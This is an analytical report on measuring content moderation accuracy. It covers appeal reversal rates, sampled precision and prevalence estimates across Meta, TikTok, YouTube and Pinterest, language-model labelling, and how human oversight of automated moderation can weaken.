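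Tumblr is a much smaller case. Its owner, Automattic, approved 3,488 user appeals in the second half of 2025 and rejected 3,935. Another 865 were duplicates. The success rate is 47% without the duplicates and 42% with them, so it depends on how a company counts repeat appeals.

### Automated and human decisions compared

Meta does not publish separate reversal rates for removals by software and by people. Its figures for different rules allow a rough comparison, because software makes nearly all removals under some rules and few under others.

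| Facebook rule | Automated share of removals | Complaints per 100 removals | Reversals per 100 complaints | Reversals per 100 removals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 99.4% | 3.6 | 27.2 | 1.0 |
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 93.6% | 13.7 | 55.1 | 7.6 |
| Cybersecurity | 90.7% | 2.6 | 93.6 | 2.5 |
| Hateful conduct | 49.1% | 21.4 | 11.6 | 2.5 |
| Bullying and harassment | 14.7% | 23.0 | 17.3 | 4.0 |
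| Violence and incitement | 11.1% | 17.6 | 16.2 | 2.8 |

Under the three mostly automated rules together, 44% of complaints succeeded, compared with 15% under the other three. But users complained about only 5% of removals in the first group and 21% in the second, so reversals came to 2.4% of all removals in the mostly automated group and 3.3% in the other. Software therefore looks about three times as unreliable when reversals are measured against complaints, but slightly better when they are measured against all removals. Neither comparison is conclusive, because the rules also differ in how difficult they are to apply.

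Some of Meta's other decisions are almost entirely automated. Software made practically all of Facebook's demotions for things like nudity, graphic violence and drugs, and Meta lifted 56% of the demotions that users contested. It also lifted 36% of the contested limits on earning money from a post, all of which software had imposed. These are high rates, although Meta says a demotion doesn't mean the post broke a rule.

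By contrast, only 4.5% of complaints succeeded against demotions for misinformation that fact-checkers had rated, even though software applied 78% of those demotions. People had usually judged the claim first, and software then extended their verdict to other posts. This could explain the low success rate, though staff who handle complaints may also be reluctant to overrule a fact-checker.

Meta publishes an "automation overturn rate", the share of automated actions that it later reversed. The rate was 4.1% for Facebook and Instagram together. For posts on Facebook, it ranged by language from 5.9% in Slovenian to 24.7% in Maltese, with English at 10.7% and Italian at 23.1%. Meta calls the measure only "directionally" approximate, because some errors are never reversed and some posts are restored even though removing them was not an error. There is no matching rate for human decisions.

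A low overturn rate can also mean that few people could find the mistakes. The rate for Irish was 6.3%, well below the rate for English, but Meta had no Irish-language reviewers. The low rate is therefore poor evidence that software made fewer mistakes in Irish, though it may have.

TikTok's totals suggest that roughly 1.6% to 5.0% of its automated removals in early 2026 ended in reinstatement. Software removed 178.0 million videos, and only 6.0 million other removals may have involved a person. TikTok reinstated 8.84 million videos. Even if it reversed all 6.0 million removals that may have involved a person, at least 2.8 million reinstatements were of automated removals, which gives the lower figure. The upper figure assumes that all 8.84 million reinstatements were of automated removals. Both figures ignore cases that ran from one quarter into the next.

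TikTok reinstated about the same share of removed videos after software took over more of the work. The share was 4.77% in the last quarter of 2025, based on totals reported by IT-Online, and 4.80% in the first quarter of 2026. Over the same period, removals that may have involved a person fell by almost three-quarters. This is consistent with TikTok reversing automated removals about as often as those that may have involved a person. It is weak evidence that the two kinds of removal were equally accurate, because reversals also depend on who complained and who decided the complaints.

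### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

TikTok (2026) presents its reinstatement rate of under 5% as data on the accuracy of its moderation. To see what we can learn from such a rate, suppose a platform removes 100 million posts, users appeal 1% of the removals, and the platform reverses 30% of the appealed removals. If every appeal decision is correct, the platform has found 300,000 wrongful removals, or 0.3% of all removals.

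Nobody checked the other 99 million removals again. If all of them were right, the true error rate is 0.3%. If 5% of them were wrong, it is 5.25%, and the platform has found only about one mistake in 18. The appeal figures are consistent even with the implausible case in which all 99 million were wrong and the error rate was 99.3%.

To narrow the range, one has to know how users decide whether to appeal. Let *r* be the reversal rate and *k* the number of times more likely a user is to appeal a wrongful removal than a justified one. If appeal decisions are correct:

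share of all removals that were wrong = *r* / (*r* + (1 − *r*)*k*)

With a reversal rate of 30%, the results are:

| How much likelier users are to appeal a wrongful removal (*k*) | True error rate |
|---|---|
| Half as likely | 46% |
| Equally likely | 30% |
| 5 times | 7.9% |
| 10 times | 4.1% |
| 50 times | 0.8% |
| About 142 times, so that every wronged user appeals | 0.3% |

PPC Land reads the 35% as if *k* were 1, meaning that the people who complained were a random sample. TikTok's use of its reinstatement rate comes close to the opposite assumption, that nearly everyone with a good case complains and wins. The appeal rate doesn't appear in the formula and only limits how large or small *k* can be, so a platform where 10% of users appeal has a narrower but still wide range of possible error rates.

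The 1% in the example is realistic for the EU as a whole. The Commission's 165 million complaints average about 41 million per half-year, compared with 3.8 billion restrictions in the database for six months of 2026. This comparison is rough because both totals have probably changed over time. Users contest a much larger share of some decisions, such as removals of Facebook posts.

### Who complains and who gives up

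*k* may not be large, even though people who did nothing wrong have more reason to complain. Facebook's figures suggest that other things also affect whether users appeal. Users contested 23% of removals for bullying but only 1.4% of Marketplace removals. A person accused of bullying may feel insulted and want to argue, while a seller can post another listing. If software wrongly removes an old photograph or a two-word comment, many users won't notice or won't think it worth appealing. A spammer with a thousand accounts may contest every closure automatically, since appeals are free.

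Some people give up after the first refusal. In *Why is TikTok penalising content designed to highlight misinformation?*, the British fact-checking organisation Full Fact describes how TikTok removed a video meant to encourage critical thinking under its rule against violent and criminal behaviour. TikTok said automated systems had identified the violation. It rejected Full Fact's appeal and lifted the penalty on the account only after Full Fact's staff completed a quiz about the rules. In a count of appeals, this case would support TikTok's original decision.

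Appeal figures also depend on whether users can appeal. Instagram's reversals fell to almost nothing in 2020 because Facebook had cut back on appeals. According to X (2025), an auditor saw no out-of-court disputes involving X between August 2024 and June 2025. X's users probably had decisions to dispute, but they may not have known about the outside bodies, and Appeals Centre Europe doesn't cover X.

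### When the reversal is the mistake

The 0.3% in the example is a minimum error rate only if the people or software deciding the appeals make no mistakes. Suppose they get one appeal in five wrong, whether or not the removal was justified. For 30% of the million appeals to succeed, about 167,000 of the appealed removals must have been wrong. The platform would reverse about 133,000 of these and refuse to reverse the other 33,000. It would also restore about 167,000 posts that did break the rules. More than half of the 300,000 reversals would be mistakes, and the proven error rate would fall from 0.3% to 0.17%.

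A platform can also have good reason to reverse a decision that was right at the time. A user may prove their identity after the platform has closed their account as a fake, or explain a joke that no reviewer could have understood from the post alone. The platform may have changed the rule in the meantime.

Reversals can come in batches too. When users appealed removals under Meta's cybersecurity rule, Meta restored 94% of the posts, a far higher share than under any other major rule. One possible explanation is that software had blocked a harmless web address and Meta then restored every post containing it. If so, the 38,730 restorations could reflect a handful of errors. The other 1.5 million removals under that rule could have been largely correct, or could have included many more posts with addresses that nobody rechecked.

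### Appeals Centre Europe's results

An outside body has no reason to defend the platform's first decision, so its results might seem a better test. Appeals Centre Europe received more than 24,000 disputes from April 2025 to March 2026, of which about 12,400 were eligible, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). It made 10,285 decisions and found for the user in 88% of them.

Most of those victories were default decisions, which don't show whether the platform was right. The centre can issue one in the user's favour, without judging the case, if a platform does not send the disputed content within 30 days. Defaults made up 72% of the total. The centre examined content in only 2,907 cases and disagreed with the platform in 1,714 of them, or 59%. The table separates the two kinds of decision. The figures in its first column are approximate for each type of dispute.

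| Dispute | Default decisions | Decisions after seeing the content | Disagreed with the platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspended accounts | about 5,000 | under 150 | 35% |
| Removed posts | about 1,200 | nearly 600 | 52% |
| Posts left up | about 1,100 | over 2,100 | 63% |
| All disputes | 7,378 | 2,907 | 59% |

Account suspensions are the least well tested. Meta supplied content in fewer than 100 of the more than 4,600 eligible disputes about suspended Facebook and Instagram accounts. The centre asks for the last post that supposedly broke the rules. Some platforms reply that they can't find it, while others send something of little use, such as the user's profile text. Software closes nearly all the accounts that Facebook shuts down, so some suspensions may not stem from any single post. That would explain some of the missing content, but it would also leave those users with nothing specific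 to dispute.

The 59% also depends on who brings the cases, so it is not an estimate of how often platforms are wrong. About a third of the cases the centre examined came from just three organisations that collect hate speech, and the centre agreed with those organisations 68% of the time. Without their cases, the overall rate would be about 54%. This mix may also explain why the rate has risen. In its first report (2025), which counted decisions up to August 2025, the centre disagreed with platforms in about 52% of the cases where it saw the content.

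The centre can also disagree with a platform that hasn't misapplied a clear rule. In one French case, Meta had found nothing wrong with a post saying that people who don't identify as strictly male or female should see a psychiatrist. The centre recommended removal, relying on Meta's stated principles and its position against harmful stereotypes. Another body might have reached the opposite conclusion from the same text.

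A decision in the user's favour often changes nothing. The three organisations received more than 1,000 decisions, and the centre knows of only a handful of cases where the platform acted on its recommendation. Judging by the default decisions, platforms seem never to have seriously answered many of the disputes, though they may suspect the centre of encouraging complaints because they pay it a fee for each dispute it decides.

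### Posts that stayed up

Appeals reveal even less about harmful posts that nobody removed. A user whose video is taken down usually gets a notice and has a reason to object. A harmful post that stays up leads to an appeal only if someone sees it, reports it, has the report rejected and cares enough to contest that decision. Posts that spread among people who like them may never be reported.

Suppose a platform's software misses 500,000 rule-breaking posts. Viewers report 25,000 of them, and the platform removes 15,000 and leaves up the other 10,000. People appeal 1,000 of the decisions to leave a post up and win 300. The appeal figures then show 300 mistakes, although 485,000 rule-breaking posts were still up before those appeals.

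On Facebook, people contested about 1.9 million decisions to leave up a reported post in the first half of 2025, and Meta removed the post in 9.8% of these cases. For ads and other business content, Meta acted on 803 of 306,193 complaints, or 0.3%. People may often report ads that merely annoy them, but Appeals Centre Europe disagreed with platforms in 15 of the 30 disputes it examined over paid content and 36 of the 45 over suspected scams. These results are a reason to doubt that 99.7% of the complaints to Meta were baseless, though the samples are far too small and selective to give an error rate for ads.

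Tumblr's report appeals provide almost no usable data. In the second half of 2025, Tumblr received 153 appeals from people who had reported something. It approved one, and 144 were invalid because they did not contest an earlier decision. In the first half of the year, 159 of 161 appeals were invalid and Tumblr approved none, according to Automattic's *Report Appeals*.

Organised groups can find some posts that ordinary users don't report. The Slovak association digiQ took posts attacking Roma, migrants and other groups to Appeals Centre Europe, which disagreed with the platform in 84% of the cases it examined. The centre says most of these posts had either got past automated filters or received no assessment from the platform. HateAid describes a related problem with "algospeak", code words that people easily understand but filters miss. These cases show where to look for unreviewed harmful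 posts, but they can't be used to estimate how many there are, because the groups searched for bad examples.

### How to turn appeals into a measurement

A platform could learn much more by rechecking a random sample of the removals that nobody appealed. In the example of 100 million removals, staff might check 1,000 of the 99 million unappealed cases and find that 50 were wrong. The estimated error rate for unappealed removals would then be 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3.6% to 6.4%. Adding the mistakes found through appeals puts the overall rate at roughly 5.2%, whereas appeals alone show only that it is between 0.3% and 99.3%.

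The work would be cheap. If two people independently spent five minutes on each case, they would need about 167 hours in total to review the sample. Repeating it for each of the EU's 24 official languages would take about 4,000 hours, or 500 eight-hour shifts. For Maltese or Irish, finding two qualified reviewers might be a bigger obstacle than the cost.

The reviewers should not know which cases came from real appeals, or whether software or a person made the original decision. Otherwise they may look harder for mistakes in some cases than in others. Separate samples of automated and human removals would let a platform compare their error rates, which Meta's current figures don't allow. To detect a difference between error rates of 3% and 5% with reasonable confidence, a platform would need about 1,500 cases in each sample.

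An unappealed case comes without the user's explanation, so reviewers may uphold a removal they would have reversed if the user had told them the post was a quotation or a joke. The platform could ask the sampled users for a comment, but many wouldn't reply. It should also have experts recheck a sample of decided appeals, including refusals, to find out how often appeal decisions are wrong.

Meta already audits random samples of decisions by both software and reviewers, and it publishes a precision estimate based on samples. Its Facebook report for early 2025, however, gave only the overturn rate as an indicator of accuracy. An outside body could check such random samples, but it would need the posts themselves, which platforms don't yet send reliably even when a user has asked for a review.

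## What sampled error rates reveal

Staff can recheck a random sample of any group of decisions or posts, as in the earlier example of removals that nobody appealed. They then assume that the rest of the group has the same error rate.

The DSA Observatory's *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* reports that outside experts commissioned by Facebook asked the company in 2019 for precision and recall figures for both human and automated decisions. They also warned against using reversal rates as the only public measure of accuracy. Facebook replied that ambiguous cases would complicate such measures, although it already used them internally. Its parent company, Meta, first published worldwide precision figures in December 2025.

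### How many labels an estimate needs

If a fraction *p* of a random sample of *n* removals turn out to be correct, the standard error of that estimate is:

standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

About 95% of samples give a result within 1.96 standard errors of the true value. If staff recheck 1,000 removals and find that 910 were correct, they can estimate precision at 91%, give or take 1.8 percentage points. Rechecking about 3,150 removals would narrow the margin to one point, whether the platform removed a million posts or a billion. At thirty seconds each, this would take around 26 hours.

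Estimates for each language and rule require far more labels, because each combination needs its own sample. For the EU's 24 official languages and, say, 12 rules, the same margin of error requires about 900,000 labels, or some 940 eight-hour shifts. A single worldwide sample can't replace these because it may miss less common languages entirely. If one removal in 10,000 is in Maltese, a sample of 3,150 removals has a 73% chance of containing none in Maltese.

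Prevalence is harder to estimate than precision because violations are rare among the posts people see. Liu (2019) explains in *Estimating the prevalence of rare events* that YouTube needs roughly 100 rule-breaking videos in a sample to keep the relative error within 20%. Finding that many takes about 100,000 labels if one view in 1,000 is of a rule-breaking video, and about a million if one in 10,000 is.

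Platforms reduce this cost by sampling more heavily where software suspects a violation and then correcting for the uneven sampling. Suppose 1,000 out of a million views are of posts that break the rules, and a classifier gives high scores to 10,000 views, including 900 of those 1,000. Labelling 10,000 views at random would find about ten violations, with a standard error of 32% of the true value. If staff instead label 2,000 high-scoring views and 8,000 others, they should find about 181. Each violation found in the high-scoring group then counts as five views, and each one in the other group as about 124. The estimate is still right on average, and the standard error falls to 13%.

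This method is weakest for the posts that software fails to recognise. In the example, the 8,000 lower-scoring views contain only 0.8 violations on average. About 45% of such samples will contain none, and staff will then estimate prevalence at around 0.09% instead of 0.1%. People trying to evade the rules may also learn to make low-scoring videos, so Liu suggests drawing part of the sample without regard to the scores.

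Pinterest uses a similar method every day. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues report in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026) that the method found 6 to 11 times as many violations in samples of the same size. With 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day for each of three policy areas, Pinterest can typically detect a change of 5% to 6.5% in prevalence from one week to the next.

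### Meta's wrongful removals

For the third quarter of 2025, Meta reported that its precision, the share of removals that were correct, was more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. By the end of June 2026, it put precision at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram. At the later rates, about 9 million of every 100 million removals on Facebook are mistakes, and about 8 million of every 100 million on Instagram.

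If up to 10% of Facebook's 23.8 million EU removals of ordinary posts in the first half of 2025 were wrong, there were up to 2.4 million mistakes. Users won 786,000 reversals, about a third as many, so appeals alone would prove a much lower error rate. The comparison is rough because the 10% figure is worldwide and covers the following quarter.

Meta also says it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content produced. This rate covers the same mistakes but divides them by all posts, over 99% of which Meta never removed. It measures how likely any one post is to be removed by mistake. The one-in-ten figure is more useful to someone whose post has already been removed.

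When most removals are for spam, a platform's overall precision can hide a high error rate under another rule. If a platform removes 300 million posts for spam with 95% precision and 5 million for violence with 70% precision, its overall precision is 94.6%. Applying that figure to the violence rule would suggest 270,000 wrongful removals, when the true number is 1.5 million. Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) explains that the company avoids this problem by estimating mistakes separately for each type of harm and adding them up. But when a group has too few samples, Meta uses the precision of a larger group, so a small category with an unusually high error rate could look as accurate as the larger group.

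The share of Instagram's removals that were wrongful fell from up to 13% to about 8% while Meta was replacing reviewers with language models. This fits the company's claim that the models make fewer mistakes, but a change in what Instagram removes could have the same effect. Meta's *Precision* (2025) says the measure covers most enforcement actions, so a change in coverage could also affect the figures.

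SMEX, a digital rights organisation based in Lebanon, objected that Meta had earlier reported fewer mistakes partly because it was removing less. Precision measures mistakes relative to removals, so removing less does not automatically improve it. But a platform can raise its precision by removing only the most obvious violations, which leaves more of the less obvious ones online.

### Views of posts that stayed up

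Prevalence, which Facebook's *Hard Questions* (2018) described as the company's main concern, provides a check on that, at least for posts that people see.

Meta has given several kinds of explanation for recent changes:

| Content | Period | Prevalence before | Prevalence after | Meta's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graphic violence, Facebook | Q3 to Q4 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | 0.15–0.16% | Changes to detection software |
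| Nudity, Instagram | Q3 to Q4 2025 | 0.06–0.07% | 0.09–0.11% | Reviewer training and workflows |
| Graphic violence, Facebook | Q4 2025 to Q2 2026 | 0.15–0.16% | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |
| Graphic violence, Instagram | Q4 2025 to Q2 2026 | 0.09–0.10% | 0.14–0.15% | Real-world events |
| Nudity, Facebook | Q4 2025 to Q2 2026 | 0.10–0.11% | 0.07–0.08% | Language models closing enforcement gaps |

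The ranges are narrow. If 0.20–0.21% is a 95% confidence interval, a simple random sample would need about 3 million labelled views to produce it. Meta may use software to choose the sample, as YouTube and Pinterest do, and so need far fewer. Sampling error is probably too small to explain the changes in the table, but the ranges don't account for labelling mistakes.

YouTube's equivalent is the *Violative View Rate*, which Google says excludes spam. The rate fell from 0.63–0.72% in late 2017, as the NZ Herald reported, to 0.16–0.18% in late 2020, according to YouTube (2021). YouTube declined to disclose the total number of views of rule-breaking videos. At the 2020 rate, they would make up about 1.7 million of every billion views.

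The two companies' figures don't show which service is safer, because YouTube combines all its rules except those on spam, while Meta reports one rule at a time. Changes to the rules also affect the figures. YouTube's rate rose slightly after it tightened its policy on online gambling in early 2025, which YouTube attributed to previously allowed videos now counting as violations. A platform can likewise lower its rate by relaxing a rule, with no change in what people see.

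### Accuracy, precision and recall at eight platforms

The table shows the figures platforms reported for their automated tools in the EU's common templates for the second half of 2025, as collected by Trujillo and colleagues. The last column is calculated from the other three.

| Service | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of test items that broke the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | at most about 1% |
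| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | under 2% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | about 7% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | about 74% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | impossible (over 100%) |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | about 96% |
| X | 98.84% | 99.80% | 98.65% | about 75% |
| YouTube, without ads | 98.92% | 86.35% | 0.15% | about 1.1% |
| YouTube, ads only | 97.70% | 96.27% | 99.96% | about 59% |

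The calculation works because accuracy counts both kinds of mistake, missed violations and harmless items that software flagged. If *P* is precision and *R* is recall, and all three figures describe the same items:

share that broke the rules = (1 − accuracy) / [(1 − *R*) + *R*(1 − *P*)/*P*]

For YouTube without ads, this gives 1.08%. A million test items would include about 10,800 violations. Software with YouTube's reported precision and recall would flag 19 items, 16 of them correctly, and miss nearly all the violations. It would still classify about 98.92% of the items correctly, because almost all of them are harmless. Software that flagged nothing would get the same score, to two decimal places.

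YouTube's 0.15% can hardly be the share of all rule-breaking videos that its software finds. The company removed 12.1 million videos worldwide in the third quarter of 2025, and software flagged 98% of them first. If those flagged videos were only 0.15% of the violations, users would have posted nearly 8 billion rule-breaking videos in three months. The figure may cover only removals that software made without a reviewer, or may be a reporting error. YouTube's recall for ads is almost 100%, so the two rows may not use the same definition.

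Facebook's 52% is more plausible and more useful. Suppose a million posts include 5,000 violations. Software with Facebook's figures would catch 2,600 of them, miss 2,400 and wrongly flag about 108 harmless posts. Its accuracy would be 99.7%, which rounds to the reported 100%. The violations that Facebook's software missed didn't necessarily stay online, because reviewers may have caught some.

TikTok's higher recall doesn't mean that it catches more violations than Facebook. About 96% of TikTok's test items seem to have broken the rules, but TikTok removes under 1% of the videos users upload, so the test items can't be a random sample of posts. If they came mainly from posts that TikTok had already flagged or removed, the 93.8% recall figure largely leaves out violations that nobody noticed. Pinterest and X seem to have used similarly selective samples.

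Snapchat's precision, recall and accuracy can't all describe the same set of items. With that precision and recall, accuracy would be at least about 88% even if every item broke the rules. Snapchat may have averaged figures from different countries or used a separate sample for each measure. Averaging could also distort the implied shares for other platforms, so the last column is best read as a consistency check.

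The EU's rules don't specify which items to test, whether a violation that a reviewer caught counts as one that software missed, or who decides the correct answer. The platforms also divided their figures differently. Trujillo and colleagues found that only Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 official EU languages, while X covered seven. TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube reported by country instead, and Pinterest gave no breakdown. Figures for Belgium, for example, can't show whether a tool works better in Dutch than in French.

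### The labeller as a measuring instrument

Every one of these figures also depends on the person or model that labels the sample. If the labeller recognises a fraction *r* of violations and wrongly flags a fraction *f* of harmless items, Dobi and colleagues show that the measured prevalence is:

measured prevalence = *r* × true prevalence + *f* × (1 − true prevalence)

Suppose the true prevalence is 0.1%, and the labeller recognises 90% of violations and wrongly flags only one harmless item in 1,000. The measured prevalence would be 0.19%, almost twice the true value, because harmless items are so common that the wrong flags outnumber the correct ones.

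If a platform knows *r* and *f*, it can correct for them:

true prevalence = (measured prevalence − *f*) / (*r* − *f*)

But estimating a small *f* takes a lot of work. Experts would have to recheck around 100,000 harmless items to measure a rate of one in 1,000 to within about 20%.

Meta's figures depend heavily on the people who label the samples. When the measured prevalence of graphic violence on Facebook rose in 2024, Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024* (2024) attributed the increase to better training for these labellers and said it did not mean there was more such content. Similar changes raised several of Meta's figures in late 2025.

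If that explanation is right, the earlier figures were too low. On Instagram, measured prevalence of nudity rose from about 0.065% to 0.10% at the end of 2025. If users saw the same amount of nudity in both quarters and labellers never mistook harmless posts for nudity, the earlier labellers missed about 35% of the nudity that the later ones would have caught.

Meta's use of AI to help measure prevalence could explain part of the 2026 fall in nudity on Facebook. Meta said in March that its next reports would reflect the new method, but its overview for the first half of the year credited only the language models it uses for enforcement and did not mention the change in measurement. The fall was about 0.03 percentage points, slightly less than the rise on Instagram that Meta had attributed mostly to reviewer training. The change in labelling could therefore account for the whole fall, although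 the models may well have removed more nudity too.

Meta could separate the two effects by having both people and the model label the same sample for a few months. When Pinterest updates the classifier that helps choose its sample, it similarly compares estimates based on the old and new scores.

An audit does not necessarily solve this problem. According to Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls* (2022), an outside auditor found that Meta had fairly stated its enforcement figures for the last quarter of 2021. But the auditor used criteria that Meta had specified, and warned that other acceptable techniques could give materially different results.

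### When the checker repeats the mistakes

A labeller's independent mistakes tend to make a platform look worse than it is. Suppose a platform removes 100,000 posts, 10,000 of them wrongly, so its precision is 90%. A labeller who makes random mistakes on 5% of items would approve 85,500 of the justified removals and 500 of the wrongful ones, so the platform would report a precision of 86%.

Shared mistakes have the opposite effect. If a labelling model approves all the justified removals but also repeats 80% of the original mistakes, it will approve 98,000 removals. The platform would report 98% accuracy, and its error rate would leave out most of the posts it wrongly removed.

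Prevalence estimates can be even less accurate, because the rule-breaking posts still online are the ones the enforcement system failed to remove. Suppose users post 10,000 rule-breaking videos, and a model with 90% recall removes 9,000 of them and judges the other 1,000 harmless. If the same model labels the prevalence sample and gives the same answers, it will find no violations, although those 1,000 videos are still online.

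How far this applies to Meta depends on how much its labelling models differ from its enforcement models, and on how many labels people still check. Meta says its experts remain in charge of measuring performance, but they could do that while a model labels most of the sample.

Pinterest's system shows how a company can limit the risk. Its labelling model is separate from its enforcement models, and the labels never lead to a removal. Before using the model to measure a new rule, Pinterest compares the model's answers with the majority verdict of three people. After that, people check a random part of each day's sample, and when prevalence changes suddenly, they also recheck the posts that most influenced the result.

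Even separate models can share blind spots, for instance if neither understands a new code word, so human checks matter most in such cases. Pinterest's method can label more than a million items a day at about 5% of the cost of human labelling alone, which lets the company measure prevalence daily instead of monthly or quarterly.

Comparing a classifier with human labels once is not enough. *Calibrate-Extrapolate* (2024) describes a common approach in which researchers make this comparison on one dataset and use the result to estimate prevalence in another. This works only if certain relationships stay stable. If new slang cuts a model's recall from 90% to 60%, measured prevalence will fall by a third (ignoring false alarms), even if people see just as many violations as before.

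### How much human reviewers disagree

Human labels are an imperfect standard too. Dobi and colleagues compared labels from single reviewers, panels and language models with labels that policy experts had decided on. The table shows the results for one policy area, in percentage points relative to a single trained reviewer. *F1* combines precision and recall into one score.

| Labeller | Recall | Harmless items wrongly flagged | F1 |
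|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of three people | +3.3 | −1.9 | +3.4 |
| Majority of three model runs | −5.0 | −2.7 | −1.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +4.0 | +3.3 | +0.2 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | −8.0 | −2.7 | −3.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −14.0 | −2.7 | −8.8 |

Three people did better than one, so a single reviewer's answer sometimes depends on who gets the case. Meta reduces this problem for some samples by having two people label an item and a third settle any disagreement. If each person independently makes a mistake on 10% of items, this procedure cuts the error rate to 2.8%. It helps much less when a rule is so unclear that reviewers misread it the same way.

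The choice of model can matter more than the choice between people and models. Recall differed by 18 points between Gemini and Claude. If a single reviewer caught 80% of violations, Gemini would catch 84% and Claude 66%. Replacing Gemini with Claude would then lower measured prevalence by about a fifth, not counting any harmless posts that either model flagged. Newer models may agree more closely, but a platform would have to repeat the comparison at every update to find out.

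These error rates don't apply directly to ordinary posts. Some models' rate of wrongly flagging harmless items was 2.7 percentage points lower than the single reviewer's, so the reviewer must have wrongly flagged at least 2.7% of them. At that rate, a true prevalence of 0.1% would be measured as almost 3%, far above the figures Meta publishes for individual rules. Most harmless posts are probably much easier to judge than the ones in Pinterest's test. Dobi and colleagues also say that the posts their model wrongly flags are usually borderline, such as a picture that almost breaks the nudity rule.

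### Outside tests of what stayed up

Outsiders can avoid relying on a platform's labeller by compiling their own list of harmful posts and checking how the platform handled them. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, reports that user-written corrections on Instagram covered 3% of the false posts that one fact-checking website had debunked. This figure resembles recall, but it measures notes instead of removals, and many false posts don't break Meta's rules. A fact-checker's list is also not a random sample of falsehoods.

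Another test seems to contradict Meta's account of steady prevalence in most areas. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Meta's lax community standards have led to increased harassment* that the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, found that hateful comments on Facebook had quadrupled since 2025. Facebook had also cut back its enforcement, acting on 3.4 million pieces of hateful content in early 2025, the fewest since 2018, according to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*.

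Both findings could be correct. Meta measures violations of its current rules, which it loosened in January 2025, so some comments that the campaign group considers hateful no longer count. Prevalence would not show an increase in those comments, however many people saw them.

In September 2026 the Oversight Board's *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views* overturned Meta's decision to leave up a deepfake of a local politician, because the video contained hate speech against refugees. The Board chooses its cases, so its rulings can reveal individual mistakes but can't provide an error rate.

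The Bluesky study described earlier comes closest to an independent measure of recall, because researchers labelled 1,000 random posts themselves. They found that Bluesky's own system was almost always right about the posts it flagged but missed most of those it should have caught.

To repeat that test on Facebook or YouTube, researchers would need a random sample of what users post or see. The DSA gives them a legal way to get platform data, but Trujillo and colleagues note substantial barriers in practice.

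## What people still control when they review few cases

A platform that rechecks random samples of its software's decisions can estimate how often the software is wrong, even if nobody saw most of the cases. This gives people some control over how the software treats whole classes of posts. To control a single case, someone must be able to look at that post and change what happens to it.

People at a platform can correct individual decisions without controlling the rules, or change the rules without reviewing individual cases. A reviewer who restores a video of a street beating has corrected one decision, but software may remove the next thousand videos like it. An employee who adds an exception for users who condemn violence could keep all of those videos up without watching any of them.

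In *Governing Online Speech*, the legal scholar Douek (2021) argues that people still make decisions about speech when moderation is automated, because they design the systems and tell the software what to look for. They make those decisions in advance and for the whole platform. The share of cases that humans review doesn't measure this control.

### How control over the system can weaken

People who review few cases can still write the rules, label training data, set thresholds, audit samples, handle difficult cases the software refers to them, and shut a system off. All of these controls can become less effective while the same people remain formally in charge.

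Rules improve when somebody notices where they fail. A reviewer who finds that a rule doesn't fit a post can ask a supervisor, and enough of these questions will show policy staff that the wording is unclear. A language model may give a verdict without raising the question, so staff never hear about the problem.

A threshold's effect can change even if its value stays the same. On the invented platform, software restricts 130,000 posts a day without review. If an update slightly raises the scores of doubtful posts and another 13,000 a day cross the 0.95 threshold, automated restrictions rise by 10% even though no one decided to increase them.

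Audits lose value if the labelling guide goes out of date, or if a model labels the sample and repeats the enforcement model's mistakes.

Referrals depend on the software identifying which cases need a person. If a model used to refer 10% of cases and now refers 2%, it may have improved or become overconfident, and reviewers can't tell which from the cases they receive. Reviewers need the authority to correct the mistakes they find.

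The power to shut a system off depends on having something to replace it. Suppose a model decides 900 of the 1,000 cases that enter a queue each day, and the platform has kept only enough reviewers for the other 100. If staff switch the model off, the backlog grows by 900 cases a day and reaches 6,300 within a week. The platform must then choose, as platforms did in 2020, between removing doubtful posts and leaving them up.

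### Why a small human share may be acceptable

Douek mainly argues that mistakes are inevitable at this scale, so the public should debate which mistakes it prefers. Catching more of the violations usually means that a larger share of removals are mistakes. In an interview with Hendrix for *The Sunday Show* (2022), Douek gave the example of Facebook's ban on mask advertisements early in the pandemic, which also caught volunteers making masks. A looser ban would have spared the volunteers but might have let through more sellers of counterfeits. Reviewers can't determine which policy is better by checking one volunteer's post.

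Platforms also change this balance over time. Before some elections and the trial over George Floyd's killing, Facebook enforced its rules more aggressively and slowed the spread of posts. Platforms say they keep these measures temporary because they cause more false positives. Douek wants data and independent checks on such choices, which affect far more people than any single appeal.

Reviewers who look at posts one at a time can also miss the violation. Many posts in Russia's 2016 influence campaign were harmless in themselves, and the problem was that accounts misrepresented who ran them and worked together to spread the posts. Similarly, a rude comment may break no rule even if it is one of hundreds aimed at the same person.

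Appeals also represent some people's interests better than others'. Douek cites an Oversight Board report in which appeals from people whose own posts Facebook had removed outnumbered appeals against other people's posts by 20 to one. This is probably because people care more about their own posts, not because Facebook is 20 times worse at removing posts than at leaving them up. A system built around complaints will therefore tend to neglect people harmed by what stays online. In *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* (2022), Douek calls the usual focus on individual review "accountability theatre".

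Another reason to accept a smaller human share is that the work harms reviewers. EFF describes moderators who look at horrific material, often for little pay and with devastating effects on their mental health. Automation can spare them some of this, but EFF adds that the people who train the models face similar conditions.

Automation can also make the remaining jobs worse. Suppose reviewers examine 50,000 posts a day, 2,000 of them graphic. If a model handles half of the graphic posts and almost all of the others, reviewers might be left with 5,000 posts, 1,000 of them graphic. Graphic posts would then make up 20% of their work instead of 4%. If the staff were also cut to a tenth, each reviewer would see five times as many graphic posts a day.

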